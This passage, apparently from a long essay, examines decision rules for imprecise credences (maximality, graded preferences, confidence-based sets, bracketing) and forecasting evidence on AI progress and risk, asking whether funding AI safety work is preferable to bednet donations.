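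Thornley's rule permits AI safety work if that work is uniquely best on some member of the funder's set, and recommends it if it comes first on the number she would give if pressed. Bednets or a campaign to pause AI development may come first on another member, and the rule then permits that too. Nor does the rule help when the only options are a programme that may backfire and doing nothing, because each is best on some members of her set and no lottery between them is better than either on every member.

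### Preferring one option to a degree

Magnus Vinding keeps the expected value intervals but argues that preferences should come in degrees. He objects, as Lewis did, that a single probability function can block a preference that all the others strongly support. Suppose a group of people will be tortured for life unless someone acts, and the expected effect of acting ranges from preventing all of the torture to adding a nanosecond of it. Maximality permits doing nothing, even with a thousand times as many victims. Trivial evidence that ruled out the added nanosecond would make acting obligatory.

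Small changes in the set can have the same effect. If the upper end of *p* moves from 0.47 to 0.48, the funder no longer prefers Grant A to the Sure grant. Clifton and DiGiovanni accept that the edges of a credal set are vague, so the funder may have no reason to choose one of these values over the other.

Vinding illustrates his approach with a simple formula. If one option has a higher expected value on every member, he fully prefers it, as maximality does. Otherwise, the degree to which he favors X over Y is

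(midpoint of X's interval − midpoint of Y's interval) ÷ (half the width of X's interval + half the width of Y's interval)

Grant A's interval runs from −2 to 6, so its midpoint is 2 and its half-width is 4. Grant B's runs from −4 to 4, so its midpoint is 0 and its half-width is also 4. The degree to which the rule favors Grant A over Grant B is (2 − 0) ÷ (4 + 4), or 0.25, a mild preference. When the upper end of *p* moves from 0.47 to 0.48, the degree to which it favors Grant A over the Sure grant falls only from 1 to about 0.96.

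The rule also restores a preference for bednets. In the earlier example, a donation that saved one child was worth between −1 and 3 lives, including its long-run effects. The midpoint is 1 and the half-width is 2, so the rule favors the donation to degree 0.5 over a wish valued at zero. More uncertainty about the long run would weaken the preference but not remove it, as long as the best and worst long-run effects were equal in size.

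That condition points to a difficulty with using midpoints. Members of a credal set have no weights, so an option isn't likely to be good just because most of its interval lies above zero. Vinding replies that the midpoint is the least biased choice, because any other point would favor either optimism or pessimism. It also minimizes the largest possible distance from the true endpoints. He claims only that the midpoint rule is less arbitrary than requiring unanimity, not that it is the right rule. Except where one option is better on every member, the midpoint rule ranks options in the same order as the Hurwicz rule with equal weights, and those weights also need to be justified.

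Clifton has a more damaging objection. Adding the same background to both options can reverse the verdict. Vinding gives an example with four probability functions:

| | Function 1 | Function 2 | Function 3 | Function 4 | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Option B | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| Background | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A with background | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
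| B with background | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Every interval here has a half-width of 1. Without the background, the rule favors A to degree 0.5. With the background, it favors B to the same degree, although A is still better than B by 1 on functions 1 and 4 and worse by 1 on functions 2 and 3.

Vinding thinks this may be reasonable if the range of total outcomes matters, since the background affects which functions produce the best and worst totals. He adds that the reversal happens only where maximality has no preference. But for AI safety, the background could include everything else that happens in the world. Its value varies far more than the effect of any grant, so the functions at its two extremes would set the midpoint for every option. The half-widths would also be enormous, pushing the degree of preference toward zero. A funder could leave the background out, but then her ranking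 would depend on what she counted as background.

Clifton suggests using the midpoint of the *difference* between two options instead. In the table, A − B runs from −1 to 1 with or without the background, so the midpoint is always zero. For the grants, A − B runs from −6 to 10, so the midpoint is 2 and Grant A is still ahead. However, this rule can rank three options in a circle. Clifton isn't sure that this would be unacceptable for preferences that come in degrees.

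Whether a graded rule favors AI safety work depends on which end of the interval is further from zero. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that $100 spent on safety saves up to 100 lives in expectation or loses up to 10. The midpoint is 45 and the half-width is 55, so the rule favors the work over doing nothing to degree 45/55, or about 0.82. If the work could lose up to 100 lives, the degree would be zero. DiGiovanni says that when he tries to account for unforeseen effects, he sees no reason to think the favorable end is larger or smaller than the unfavorable one. Vinding thinks the arguments for the best strategies are stronger than those against them, and that vague endpoints would leave far fewer comparisons undecided than maximality does. His first choices are research to improve our estimates and building up money and skilled people for later use. He more tentatively suggests making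 AI systems reliably cooperative.

### Caution about the world and caution about one's own part in it

Many people prefer bets with known probabilities to bets with unknown ones, as in Ellsberg's urn. Economists call this ambiguity aversion, and the worst-case rule is an extreme form of it. Ambiguity aversion seems to count against AI safety work, whose effects are much harder to estimate than those of bednets. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) argues that this depends on whether the funder wants to avoid ambiguity in the difference she makes or in how well the world goes overall.

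Suppose the future is worth 100 units without an AI catastrophe and nothing with one, and her credence in a catastrophe ranges from 10% to 50%. A safety programme would remove a tenth of the risk, whatever its size. A health programme would add two units for certain.

| Option | Difference it makes | Total value of the world |
|---|---|---|
| Neither programme | 0 | 50 to 90 |
| Safety programme | 1 to 5 | 55 to 91 |
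| Health programme | 2 | 52 to 92 |

If the funder applies the worst-case rule to the difference she makes, she chooses the health programme, because its worst case is 2 and the safety programme's is 1. If she applies it to the total, she chooses the safety programme, because its worst case is 55 and the health programme's is 52. The safety programme does the most good when the risk is highest, which is also when the total is lowest. It therefore narrows the range of totals too, so someone who dislikes ambiguity about the world has a reason to favour it.

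Greater caution therefore has opposite effects on the two comparisons. Under the Hurwicz rule, where α is her weight on the worst case, the health programme ranks higher on the difference she makes if α is above 0.75, and the safety programme ranks higher on the total if α is above 0.25.

This assumes that the programme lowers the risk according to the most pessimistic member of her set. If the programme instead raised the risk from 50% to 51% on that member, its worst total would be 49, and the worst-case rule would rank it below doing nothing. Greaves and colleagues say only that they see no particular reason to think that work on extinction risk makes the value of the world more ambiguous, since the risk is already highly ambiguous.

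They also argue that caution about one's own difference conflicts with benevolence, which is a concern for how well the world goes. In one of their examples, a ball will be drawn from each of two urns. One urn holds equal numbers of red and black balls, and the other holds them in an unknown proportion. Two women each choose an urn to bet on. One wins if the ball from her urn is black, and the other wins if the ball from hers is red. A win on the known urn saves 10 lives, and a win on the unknown urn saves slightly more, say 10.5. If both women choose the same urn, exactly one of them will win.

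If the chance of black from the unknown urn lies between 40% and 60%, each woman prefers the known urn when α is above about 0.62. Together they save 10 lives, but they would have been certain to save 10.5 if both had chosen the unknown urn. Similarly, donors who each avoid AI safety work because they can't tell what their own money would achieve might together do less good than they could have. Greaves and colleagues don't say that such donors act wrongly, since people may have other legitimate motives, such as wanting a meaningful life.

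A related argument is about risk rather than ambiguity, and applies even when the probabilities are known. Greaves told 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, that someone who wants to be sure of making a difference shouldn't work on reducing extinction risk, because the chance that any one person changes the outcome is minuscule. She distinguished this from ordinary risk aversion, which is about the total value of the world and might favor such work or count against it.

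The argument against AI safety work also counts all the uncertainty about that work but only the measured effects of bednets. Greaves and colleagues note that the further effects of near-term projects are enormously ambiguous too, but set this aside. A donor who included those effects would not consider bednets a safe alternative, even if she cared only about the difference she herself makes.

### Settling for good enough

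Analysts who plan for conditions they can't predict often use a rule called robust satisficing. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011), in *What Makes A Good Decision?*, describe it as deciding what outcome would be good enough and looking for the option that achieves it in the widest set of circumstances. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, examine the version that researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, have developed for long-term planning.

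Suppose the funder treats each value of *p* from 0.2 to 0.6 as a possible circumstance. If an expected value of 0.5 is good enough, the Sure grant always meets that threshold. If she wants at least 1, the Sure grant never meets it, Grant A meets it when *p* is at most 0.45, which is 62.5% of the range, and Grant B meets it over the other 37.5%. She would then choose Grant A, provided the length of each part of the range is the right measure of how many circumstances it contains.

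She could equally well express the chance that the race speeds up as odds, the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Her range then runs from 0.25 to 1.5, and the two grants are equal at about 0.82. Measured this way, Grant A is good enough over about 45% of the range and Grant B over about 55%, so she would choose Grant B even though her beliefs haven't changed.

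This illustrates one of the challenges that Mogensen and Thorstad discuss. Robust satisficing may seem plausible only because people implicitly rely on probabilities, which are supposed to be unavailable under deep uncertainty. They also ask why someone should settle for a good enough result when she could try to do as well as possible and still give weight to robustness.

*Tough enough?* lists existential risk from AI among its motivating problems, but whether the rule favours AI safety work depends on what counts as "good enough". If an option only has to avoid making things worse than they would otherwise be, doing nothing meets the standard in every circumstance, while a programme that might backfire does not. If an option has to reduce the risk of catastrophe substantially, doing nothing always fails, and safety work is the natural choice if it succeeds in more circumstances than its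 rivals. A funder who is unsure whether the work helps or harms still has to choose the standard and decide how to count circumstances.

### Asking for more confidence when more is at stake

A credal set either includes a probability function or excludes it. Brian Hill, a decision theorist at HEC Paris, replaces the single set with a series of nested sets. The smallest contains only the probabilities that the funder finds most plausible, and the larger ones add probabilities that she is less willing to exclude. The stakes determine which set she should use. According to Hill's *Incomplete preferences and confidence* (2016), her preferences are indeterminate exactly when her confidence in the relevant beliefs doesn't match the stakes.

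Climate science similarly attaches different levels of confidence to different ranges. *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Policy Making* (Hill 2025) cites an assessment of how much the Earth would warm if atmospheric carbon dioxide doubled. The best estimate is 3°C. The assessment reports high confidence that the true value is likely to be between 2.5°C and 4°C, but only medium confidence that it is very likely below 5°C. A planner could use the narrower range for a cheap decision and allow for higher values before making an expensive one.

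Suppose that, in the grant example, the funder's best-supported range for *p* runs from 0.2 to 0.35, but she can't confidently exclude values up to 0.6. For a small grant, she can use the narrow range, and Grant A is then better than every other option. For a very large grant, she needs the whole range, and she then has no preference among Grant A, Grant B and the Sure grant. An improbable function can block a preference only when the stakes are high enough for her to take it into account. This partly answers Vinding's complaint without using midpoints.

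*Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making* (Hill 2018) argues that this approach copes with severe uncertainty and meets the usual standards of rationality better than its prominent rivals. But the funder needs a reason for ranking some probabilities as better supported than others. One of Vinding's critics, who raised the same objection to Hill's work, argued that a probability function belongs in a credal set only because the evidence doesn't favor any other function over it. On that view, the funder has no basis for constructing the inner sets. People who think they can tell plausible probabilities from far-fetched ones, even roughly, will find the objection less convincing.

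Hill's approach favors AI safety work if it is better than the alternatives on every function in the set that the stakes require. If the stakes are the whole future, that set will be very wide, and a funder who shares DiGiovanni's doubts will have no preference. If the stakes are what one donation could change, they may be small when measured by the fall in risk, but on Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate even $100 is worth a trillion lives. The choice of measure could decide whether she has a preference. It could also lead her to support safety work in each of a thousand small grants but have no preference about one grant of the same total size.

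## Leaving out the consequences one cannot weigh

Thornley's, Vinding's and Hill's rules all count every consequence. A donor could instead keep her credal set and maximality but apply them only to the consequences she can weigh. Many people respond to Mogensen's bednet argument in roughly this way. They know what a net does for a child but have no idea how it affects the world a thousand years from now, so they base their decision on the effect on the child.

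*Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton, DiGiovanni et al., 2025) turns this reaction into a formal theory. It divides total value among "beneficiaries", which may be people, short episodes in people's lives, or regions of space and time. The comparison between two options is clear for a beneficiary if the same option is better for that beneficiary under every member of the credal set, or if the two are equal under every member. Otherwise it is unclear, and the donor may set that beneficiary aside.

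One example is a donor's choice between the Against Malaria Foundation and Make-A-Wish. Future people get 50 units if the world's resources last and −100 if the resources run out. The chance of running out is 0.3 if the donor pays for a wish and anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8 if she pays for bednets, because the children she saves will add to the population.

| | Child who gets a net | Child who gets a wish | Future people | Total |
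|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bednets | 10 | 0 | −70 to 20 | −60 to 30 |
| Wish | 0 | 1 | 5 | 6 |

(The paper's own range starts at 0.3. At that figure bednets are never better for future people than the wish, so the comparison would not be unclear for them. Starting at 0.2 gives the example the structure it needs.)

Maximality over the totals gives no preference, because 6 lies between −60 and 30. The third column alone causes this. If we leave out future people, bednets are better by 10 to 1.

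### Asking individuals or asking groups

Bracketing comes in two versions. The bottom-up version compares the options for each beneficiary separately, drops everyone for whom the comparison is unclear, and applies maximality to the sum for the rest.

The top-down version keeps each group whose *combined* comparison is clear, unless that group is part of a larger one whose combined comparison is also clear. It prefers an option that is at least as good as the other for every group it keeps and better for at least one. In the donation example, it keeps only the group of the two children, so both versions choose bednets.

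They can also disagree. Suppose a clinic can stock only one of two medicines. Ben and Cleo each have an infection, one bacterial and the other viral, but nobody knows who has which. The credal set contains every probability from 0 to 1 that Ben has the bacterial infection. Medicine A is worth 6 to the patient with the bacterial infection and also eases Ana's cough, which is worth 1. Medicine B is worth 10 to the patient with the viral infection.

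| | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine A, if Ben's is bacterial | 1 | 6 | 0 | 7 |
| Medicine B, if Ben's is bacterial | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Medicine A, if Cleo's is bacterial | 1 | 0 | 6 | 7 |
| Medicine B, if Cleo's is bacterial | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Medicine A is better for Ben if the probability is above 0.625 and better for Cleo if it is below 0.375, so the comparison is unclear for each of them. Under the bottom-up version, we leave them both out and choose A because it is better for Ana's cough. But B does more good in total no matter who has which infection, so the comparison is clear for the three of them together. Under the top-down version, we therefore choose B.

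Kollin and colleagues prefer the top-down version because of cases like this. Choosing A violates statewise dominance, the principle that one option is better than another if its total is better in every possible state of the world. They want bracketing to agree with the total whenever the total gives a clear answer, and the top-down version always does.

They also consider a simple repair of the bottom-up version: follow the total when it is clear, and drop individuals only when it isn't. Suppose there is a fourth patient, Dan, whose prospects are so unclear that the total becomes unclear too. The repaired rule then decides by Ana's cough again, although B is still clearly better for Ben and Cleo together.

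The top-down version also has an odd result. Suppose Amy has the same cough as Ana. If the clinic considers only Ana and Ben, it chooses A, because Ana is the only one with a clear comparison. It also chooses A if it considers only Amy and Cleo. But if it considers all four together, it chooses B, by 10 to 8. Kollin and colleagues accept this result because Ben and Cleo jointly provide a strong reason for B that neither provides alone.

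Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, list a defense of the bottom-up version among the prize-winning critiques of DiGiovanni's argument. Its author, who writes as Impartial Partially, thinks altruism is concern for individual people. Ana would object if the clinic chose B. Given what the clinic knows, neither Ben nor Cleo has grounds to object to either medicine. If only one person has a complaint, the clinic should listen to that person. The top-down version instead makes Ben and Cleo count for B even though neither favors it.

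*Impartial Partially* supports this with an infinite line of people, one at every whole-number level of welfare, positive and negative. If everyone's welfare rises by 100, there is still exactly one person at each level. Someone who looks only at the overall pattern sees no improvement, though every person is better off. This is a good reason to compare outcomes person by person. But the comparison is clear for everyone on the line, so the example doesn't show that people for whom it is unclear should be given no weight.

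One commenter on the essay raised a more damaging objection. People turn to bracketing because the members of their set give different answers about which option does more good in total. In the clinic example, B does more good according to every member, yet the bottom-up version still chooses A. Impartial Partially accepts this and says that whether the theory is still "consequentialist" depends on how narrowly one uses the word.

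### What both versions have to give up

Under bracketing, a small bonus can settle a choice between incomparable options, as long as it goes to someone other than the people whose prospects are unclear. The philosopher Brian Hedden objects to this kind of reasoning, arguing that if the reasons concerning one person don't balance exactly, a small reason concerning someone else needn't settle the choice.

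Kollin and colleagues reply that Hedden assumes what he has to prove. On the bottom-up version, a person provides no reason if it is unclear which option is better for them, so there is nothing to weigh. They argue for bracketing on the grounds that it fits common sense in cases of cluelessness. This will satisfy someone who is already sure about the bednets, but Mogensen meant his argument to make people doubt that certainty.

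Both versions can also rank options in a circle. Suppose there are two people and a state of the world whose probability could be anything from 0 to 1. The first person gets 2 from option *a*, 1 from *b* and 0 from *c*. Depending on the state, the second gets 2 or 10 from *a*, 20 or 2 from *b*, and 10 or 20 from *c*. It is unclear whether *a* or *b* is better for the second person, and likewise for *b* and *c*, so the first person's payoffs decide both comparisons, and *a* beats *b* and *b* beats *c*. But *c* beats *a*, because it is better by at least 8 for the second person and worse by only 2 for the first.

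A circle like this exposes a chooser to the money pumps that Gustafsson describes. Kollin and colleagues avoid them by restricting which plans she may consider. Before bracketing anything, she discards every plan that would at some point have her choose something clearly worse in total than another workable plan. This removes every plan that gives away value for nothing. Kollin and colleagues admit that a chooser who follows this rule may not always gather information when she should, because learning something can change who ought to be left out.

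### Where to draw the line

In his series of posts, DiGiovanni doubted that anyone could set aside unclear effects without choosing arbitrarily which effects to group together. A donor might favor bednets because she is confident that they save lives and clueless about their other effects. But she could just as well group the effects so that she is confident bednets make one wonderful future less likely, by increasing extinction risk, and clueless about the rest, which would count against bednets.

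The two formal versions partly address this. The bottom-up version fixes the units before anyone looks at the options, and it counts every possible effect on each person. The top-down version covers every possible group, not just a convenient one. In both cases, the donor can no longer regroup the effects to suit a favorite project, but she still has to decide what a beneficiary is, and the result can depend on that choice.

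Another commenter on Impartial Partially's essay imagined someone who can have a tasty snack now, but only by leaving broken glass in the ground, where it will very likely injure a stranger in a hundred years. The same act also changes the chance of a lasting dictatorship, in an unknown direction. If the beneficiaries are whole persons, the stranger is left out, because her life might go better or worse overall. The snack then makes leaving the glass the better choice, which seems plainly wrong. If the beneficiaries are moments in people's lives, the injury may still count. Impartial Partially is open to using moments instead of persons.

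Possible people are a bigger problem because almost any choice eventually changes who is born, so most people in the far future will exist only if the donor chooses one particular option. Clifton raised this difficulty in his commentary on the paper and again as a judge of the competition.

Suppose Alice will live happily if the donor buys bednets and will never exist if she pays for the wish, while for Bob it is the other way round. If never existing counts as a welfare of zero, bednets are clearly better for Alice and the wish is clearly better for Bob, so neither can be left out. There may be trillions of people like each of them, and the donor can't tell which side has more at stake, so the bottom-up sum is unclear. The top-down version doesn't settle the choice either, because bednets are clearly better for the group of Alices and the wish is clearly better for the group of Bobs.

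Whether bracketing gives any advice now depends on how the donor treats people who might not exist. Mogensen finds it incredible that someone who never exists could have a level of welfare or a height. If he is right, one could say that there is no clear comparison for Alice or for Bob, so bracketing leaves both out. Impartial Partially finds this convenient but can't accept it in general. If Alice's life would be nothing but misery, that is surely a reason not to bring her into existence. If enough miserable lives are possible on each side, the choice is unclear again, which Impartial Partially treats as the correct verdict.

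The donor could also treat Alice and Bob as one beneficiary because they play the same role in two futures. Or she could use regions of space and time, which Kollin and colleagues suggest may suit the far future better. A given place in a given century exists whatever she does. If its prospects are unclear, she leaves it out, and bracketing favors bednets. But Clifton concedes that regions don't seem to matter morally. People do matter, but he thinks bracketing by persons rarely gives an answer. Two donors with the same evidence and values could therefore disagree about bednets because one brackets by persons and the other by regions, and more evidence about the consequences would not settle the disagreement.

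### AI safety and the people alive today

Kollin and colleagues argue that bracketing favors neartermism, the view that people should focus on the more immediate effects of what they do. Effects on people who live soon are usually easier to compare than effects on those who live much later. Some longtermists answer that a few lasting outcomes, such as extinction, have a clear value. Drawing on work by the philosopher Simon Friederich, Kollin and colleagues respond that knowing the value of those outcomes isn't enough to know which actions make them less likely. Cutting nuclear arsenals could weaken deterrence, for example, and research meant to prevent pandemics could help someone build a weapon.

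DiGiovanni also thinks bracketing arguably favors work with near-term benefits, but he is unsure how much weight to give its verdicts, because he still cares about the effects he sets aside.

The paper doesn't discuss the people alive today whom an AI catastrophe would kill. A commenter on Clifton's summary of it pointed out that many people who worry about AI think it may soon kill the same people who receive the bednets. If they are right, part of the case for AI safety work remains even when one leaves out the far future.

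Greaves and MacAskill's method gives a rough idea of what follows from leaving out the far future. About eight billion people are alive now. If $100 lowers the chance of a catastrophe by one in a trillion, and the catastrophe would kill all of them, it saves 0.008 of their lives in expectation, about a third of the 0.025 saved by spending $100 on bednets. The table shows how the 0.008 figure changes as its two inputs vary, with the far future left out as a whole.

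| Risk of catastrophe | Share of it that $1 billion removes | Living people saved per $100 | Preferred under bracketing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.008 | Bednets |
| 0.1% to 10% | 1% | 0.008 to 0.8 | Neither |
| 1% to 10% | 1% | 0.08 to 0.8 | AI safety work |
| 5% | −0.1% to 1% | −0.04 to 0.4 | Bednets |

The ranking now depends on the level of risk, which it did not when at least 10¹⁴ future lives were at stake. If $1 billion removes 1% of the risk, AI safety work beats bednets only when the risk is above about 0.3%. The catastrophe would also have to happen within the lifetimes of people alive today, whereas Greaves and MacAskill's 0.1% covers a whole century.

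In the last row, the work might do slight harm, which makes the comparison unclear for everyone who doesn't receive a net. Bracketing therefore leaves out almost eight billion people and bases its preference on the few who do receive nets. The top-down version gives the same result, since every group with a clear comparison includes some of those recipients. Maximality over all living people would have given no preference, whereas bracketing gives one by ignoring a possible gain ten times as large as the possible loss. Anyone who shares Lewis's and Vinding's complaint that one member of the set can block a preference will like this even less, because one member can now remove nearly the whole population from the calculation.

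Even so, the funder's question is easier to answer for living people than for the whole future. DiGiovanni doubted whether a civilization run by rogue AIs would be worse than one run by humans, but that doubt doesn't affect how bad it would be for the AIs to kill people alive today. The funder only needs to know whether the programme makes such deaths less likely over the next few decades, which is the part of the question that evidence can most easily narrow. A programme that made them less likely on every member of her set, by a large enough margin, would be better than bednets under both versions.

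## Evidence on how wide the set should be

The evidence on how wide a funder's credal set should be is indirect, because no experiment can measure the right width. It comes from how finely people can forecast world events, how well they have forecast AI, and what happened after earlier AI safety work.

### How finely people can forecast

*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) tests whether rounding forecasts makes them less accurate. The data come from the Good Judgment Project, which took part in forecasting tournaments sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. The project's 1,832 forecasters made 888,328 forecasts between 2011 and 2015 on 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date.

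Friedman and colleagues divided the probability scale into equal bins and moved each forecast to the midpoint of its bin. With three bins, for example, a forecast of 95% becomes 83.3%. They then compared Brier scores (a squared-error measure where lower is better) before and after rounding. Forecasts on the same question are not independent, so the researchers treated each of the 380 questions as one observation when testing for statistical significance.

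| Group | Average Brier score before rounding | Average increase with seven bins | With three bins | With two bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 0.153 | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained people working alone | 0.189 | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

Superforecasters are the people who ranked in the top 2% in a tournament year. Rounding increases their error by a large percentage partly because their errors were small to begin with. A forecast of 2% for an event that doesn't happen has a squared error of 0.0004. Rounding the forecast to 25%, the midpoint of the lower of two bins, raises the error to 0.0625.

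Forecasts on the average question supported about six bins, each roughly 16 percentage points wide, and the average superforecaster could use about eleven, each roughly 9 points wide. This is evidence against the idea that complicated politics always calls for a credence as wide as 0.2 to 0.8. It is weaker evidence that credences should be exact, because a rounded forecast is still a single number. The study compared fine numbers with coarse ones and did not test credal sets. Someone whose sets were about ten points wide might have lost very little accuracy.

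If a programme would do as much good by working as harm by backfiring, the funder needs to know whether its chance of success is above 50%. The middle of the seven bins runs from about 43% to 57%. Rounding the forecasts in it to 50% worsened the scores by 1.3% for all forecasters and 1.8% for superforecasters, where even a perfectly calibrated forecaster could not lose much more than 2%. The losses were statistically significant, so forecasts such as 45% or 55% contained information that rounding to 50% removed. If the same skill extended to AI safety grants, even a slight lean toward success or failure would be worth acting on.

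Participants made their forecasts an average of 76 days before the question closed, and Friedman and colleagues say that they can't use their data to describe forecasts several years ahead. The participants were also volunteers who could learn from their results. An hour of training in probabilistic reasoning increased the number of useful bins by about two thirds of a bin, while education and numeracy made no clear difference. This suggests that people can learn to be precise, at least about questions that are soon answered.

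Forecasts also become less accurate the further ahead they look. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study led by the psychologist Barbara Mellers, in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days ahead. Their greater skill extended their range by about eight months, whereas a funder who cares about the whole future would need forecasts that stay reliable for centuries.

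### Lewis's argument from better-than-chance guesses

In *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, Lewis argues that credences about the far future are fragile rather than imprecise, and he uses the forecasting record to defend acting on them. In December 2017, a forecasting site asked whether any EU country other than the United Kingdom would schedule a referendum on leaving the EU or the euro before 2019. Lewis knew little about the politics of the 27 countries. He answered 10% almost immediately, mostly because such referendums are rare, and none was scheduled.

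Someone in his position could have thought of several reasons to include a probability above 50% in her credal set. She might have known that some anti-EU parties were doing well and several countries had upcoming elections. Under maximality, she would then have had no preference between taking and refusing an even-odds bet that no referendum would be scheduled. Lewis compares her to a poker player who folds too many good hands.

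One success is weak evidence, so he also reports his average Brier score across many topics. It was about 0.115 on the scale in the table above, which gives scores half as large as the scale he uses. The median forecaster on the same questions scored about 0.16, and always answering 50% would score 0.25. Many of these forecasts were snap judgments.

Lewis thinks judging the long-run effects of charity takes reasoning similar to that behind forecasts such as whether Mick Mulvaney would last through 2019 as President Trump's chief of staff. When the media report that Trump is unhappy with Mulvaney, the forecaster has to decide how far to trust anonymous sources, how unhappy Trump is, and how much that raises the chance of a dismissal. No formula gives the answer, and she may be missing something more important. But people who make such forecasts do better than chance, and new information tends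 to improve their accuracy. Lewis infers that their guesses about which actions do more good are probably better than nothing too.

Very little skill at predicting success would be enough to make the sign of the expected effect clear. The earlier programme lowers or raises the risk by two units, so a funder who predicted success correctly 51% of the time would expect a reduction of 0.04 units.

DiGiovanni replies that nobody has direct evidence that intuitions about total consequences track the truth. He accepts the forecasting record as weak evidence for them, but thinks that biases in which considerations people think of count against them, and he sees no clear way to weigh the two. The chance that the funder is right is then itself imprecise. If it ranges from 48% to 60%, the programme's expected reduction ranges from −0.08 to 0.4 units, and she no longer has a preference.

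DiGiovanni gives several reasons why skill at forecasting politics might not carry over to AI risk. The length of the war in Ukraine depends on people and institutions whose behavior is fairly familiar, but whether a regulation prevents an AI from permanently imposing bad values, or helps to cause that outcome, may depend on mechanisms nobody has thought of. Any one campaign is also very unlikely to decide the outcome either way, and he knows of no evidence that people can estimate such small probabilities precisely.

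He adds that an expected value combines many estimates, so small imprecisions build up. Suppose a programme's benefit is the product of five factors, each of which could be up to 20% higher or lower than the funder's estimate. If she estimates the benefit at 1 unit, it could be anywhere from about 0.33 to 2.49, which is still always positive. But suppose the programme also has a harmful side effect, estimated at 0.5 units and built from five equally uncertain factors of its own. The harm then ranges from about 0.16 to 1.24. The net effect could be anything from a loss of 0.92 to a gain of 2.32, so a forecaster could be reasonably good at each of the ten estimates and still not know whether the programme does more good than harm.

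"Better than chance" is also a low standard. In a tournament described below, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that assumed current trends would continue. The algorithms did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving trends. Lewis's referendum forecast succeeded for a similar reason. A funder has no equivalent rule for AI safety, because nobody has measured the total effects of a hundred past grants. Lewis answers, correctly, that forecasters often have to go beyond base rates, as in Mulvaney's case, but those forecasters could at least start from the turnover of White House staff.

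The forecasting record should still narrow some of the funder's credences. She can reasonably trust a good forecaster on whether a company will adopt a safeguard within a year or whether a rival will release a model first, and those estimates are part of the case for a grant. The record provides much less evidence about how such events affect the far future.

### Forecasts about AI and how they have turned out

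From June to October 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats to see whether they could persuade each other. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave human extinction by 2100 a probability of 6%, while the median superforecaster gave it 1%. For a catastrophe of any kind, the figures were 20% and 9%. The Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, lists the medians for extinction caused by AI as 3% for experts and 0.38% for superforecasters, which makes the experts' figure almost eight times as high.

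Those long-range forecasts can't be scored for decades, but 38 of the tournament's 172 questions have been resolved. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, a report by the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, gives the probability each group assigned to the AI results that occurred.

| What AI systems achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
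| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Other results count against inferring that the experts are also more likely to be right about the danger. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, and the experts did worse. They expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air per year by 2024, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. Perhaps the experts simply expected faster progress in everything. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

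The Forecasting Research Institute also checked whether more accurate participants held different views about long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. A funder therefore can't use these results to decide whether to trust the people who said 3% or those who said 0.38%. But the test used only 38 questions, so it could easily have missed a modest relationship.

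The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the first question that the panel answered again after its opening round in summer 2025. Repeating questions can show whether forecasters correct for earlier misses. The underestimation seems to have continued. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, based on conversations with the institute's staff, reports that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. One of the misses it lists is a forecast that gave AI only a 5% chance of solving, in 2026, one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics.

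Astral Codex Ten gives two explanations for these errors. Because AI capabilities tend to advance together, the many misses may amount to a single piece of bad luck, which need not be repeated. Or the usual method of starting from a historical base rate and adjusting it slightly may work badly for AI, where people who reason from a big idea such as scaling laws have done better. (Scaling laws describe how models improve with more computing power and data.)

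If the method is at fault, the funder should shift her whole credal set toward faster progress but need not widen it. If she can't tell which of the two explanations is right, she has a reason to extend the set at the fast end and keep the rest. Neither change settles whether AI safety work helps or harms on balance. Faster progress could make the work more urgent, leave it too little time to help, or increase the damage from any result that developers can use to build stronger systems.

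### Disagreement about the danger is not a credal set about a grant

A spread of expert opinion doesn't by itself make a funder's own credence imprecise, so the range between the medians, 0.38% to 3%, shouldn't be treated as the width of her credal set. Individual opinions also span a much wider range than the medians do. DiGiovanni notes that superforecasters' estimates of AI risk can differ by several orders of magnitude, even after long debate.

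Even if she adopted the whole range, it would describe only the level of risk, which affects how much a grant could achieve but not whether the grant helps or backfires.

The newer surveys have the same limitation. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a 2026 round in which panelists estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's population. A funder would also need to know how much a particular grant would change that chance.

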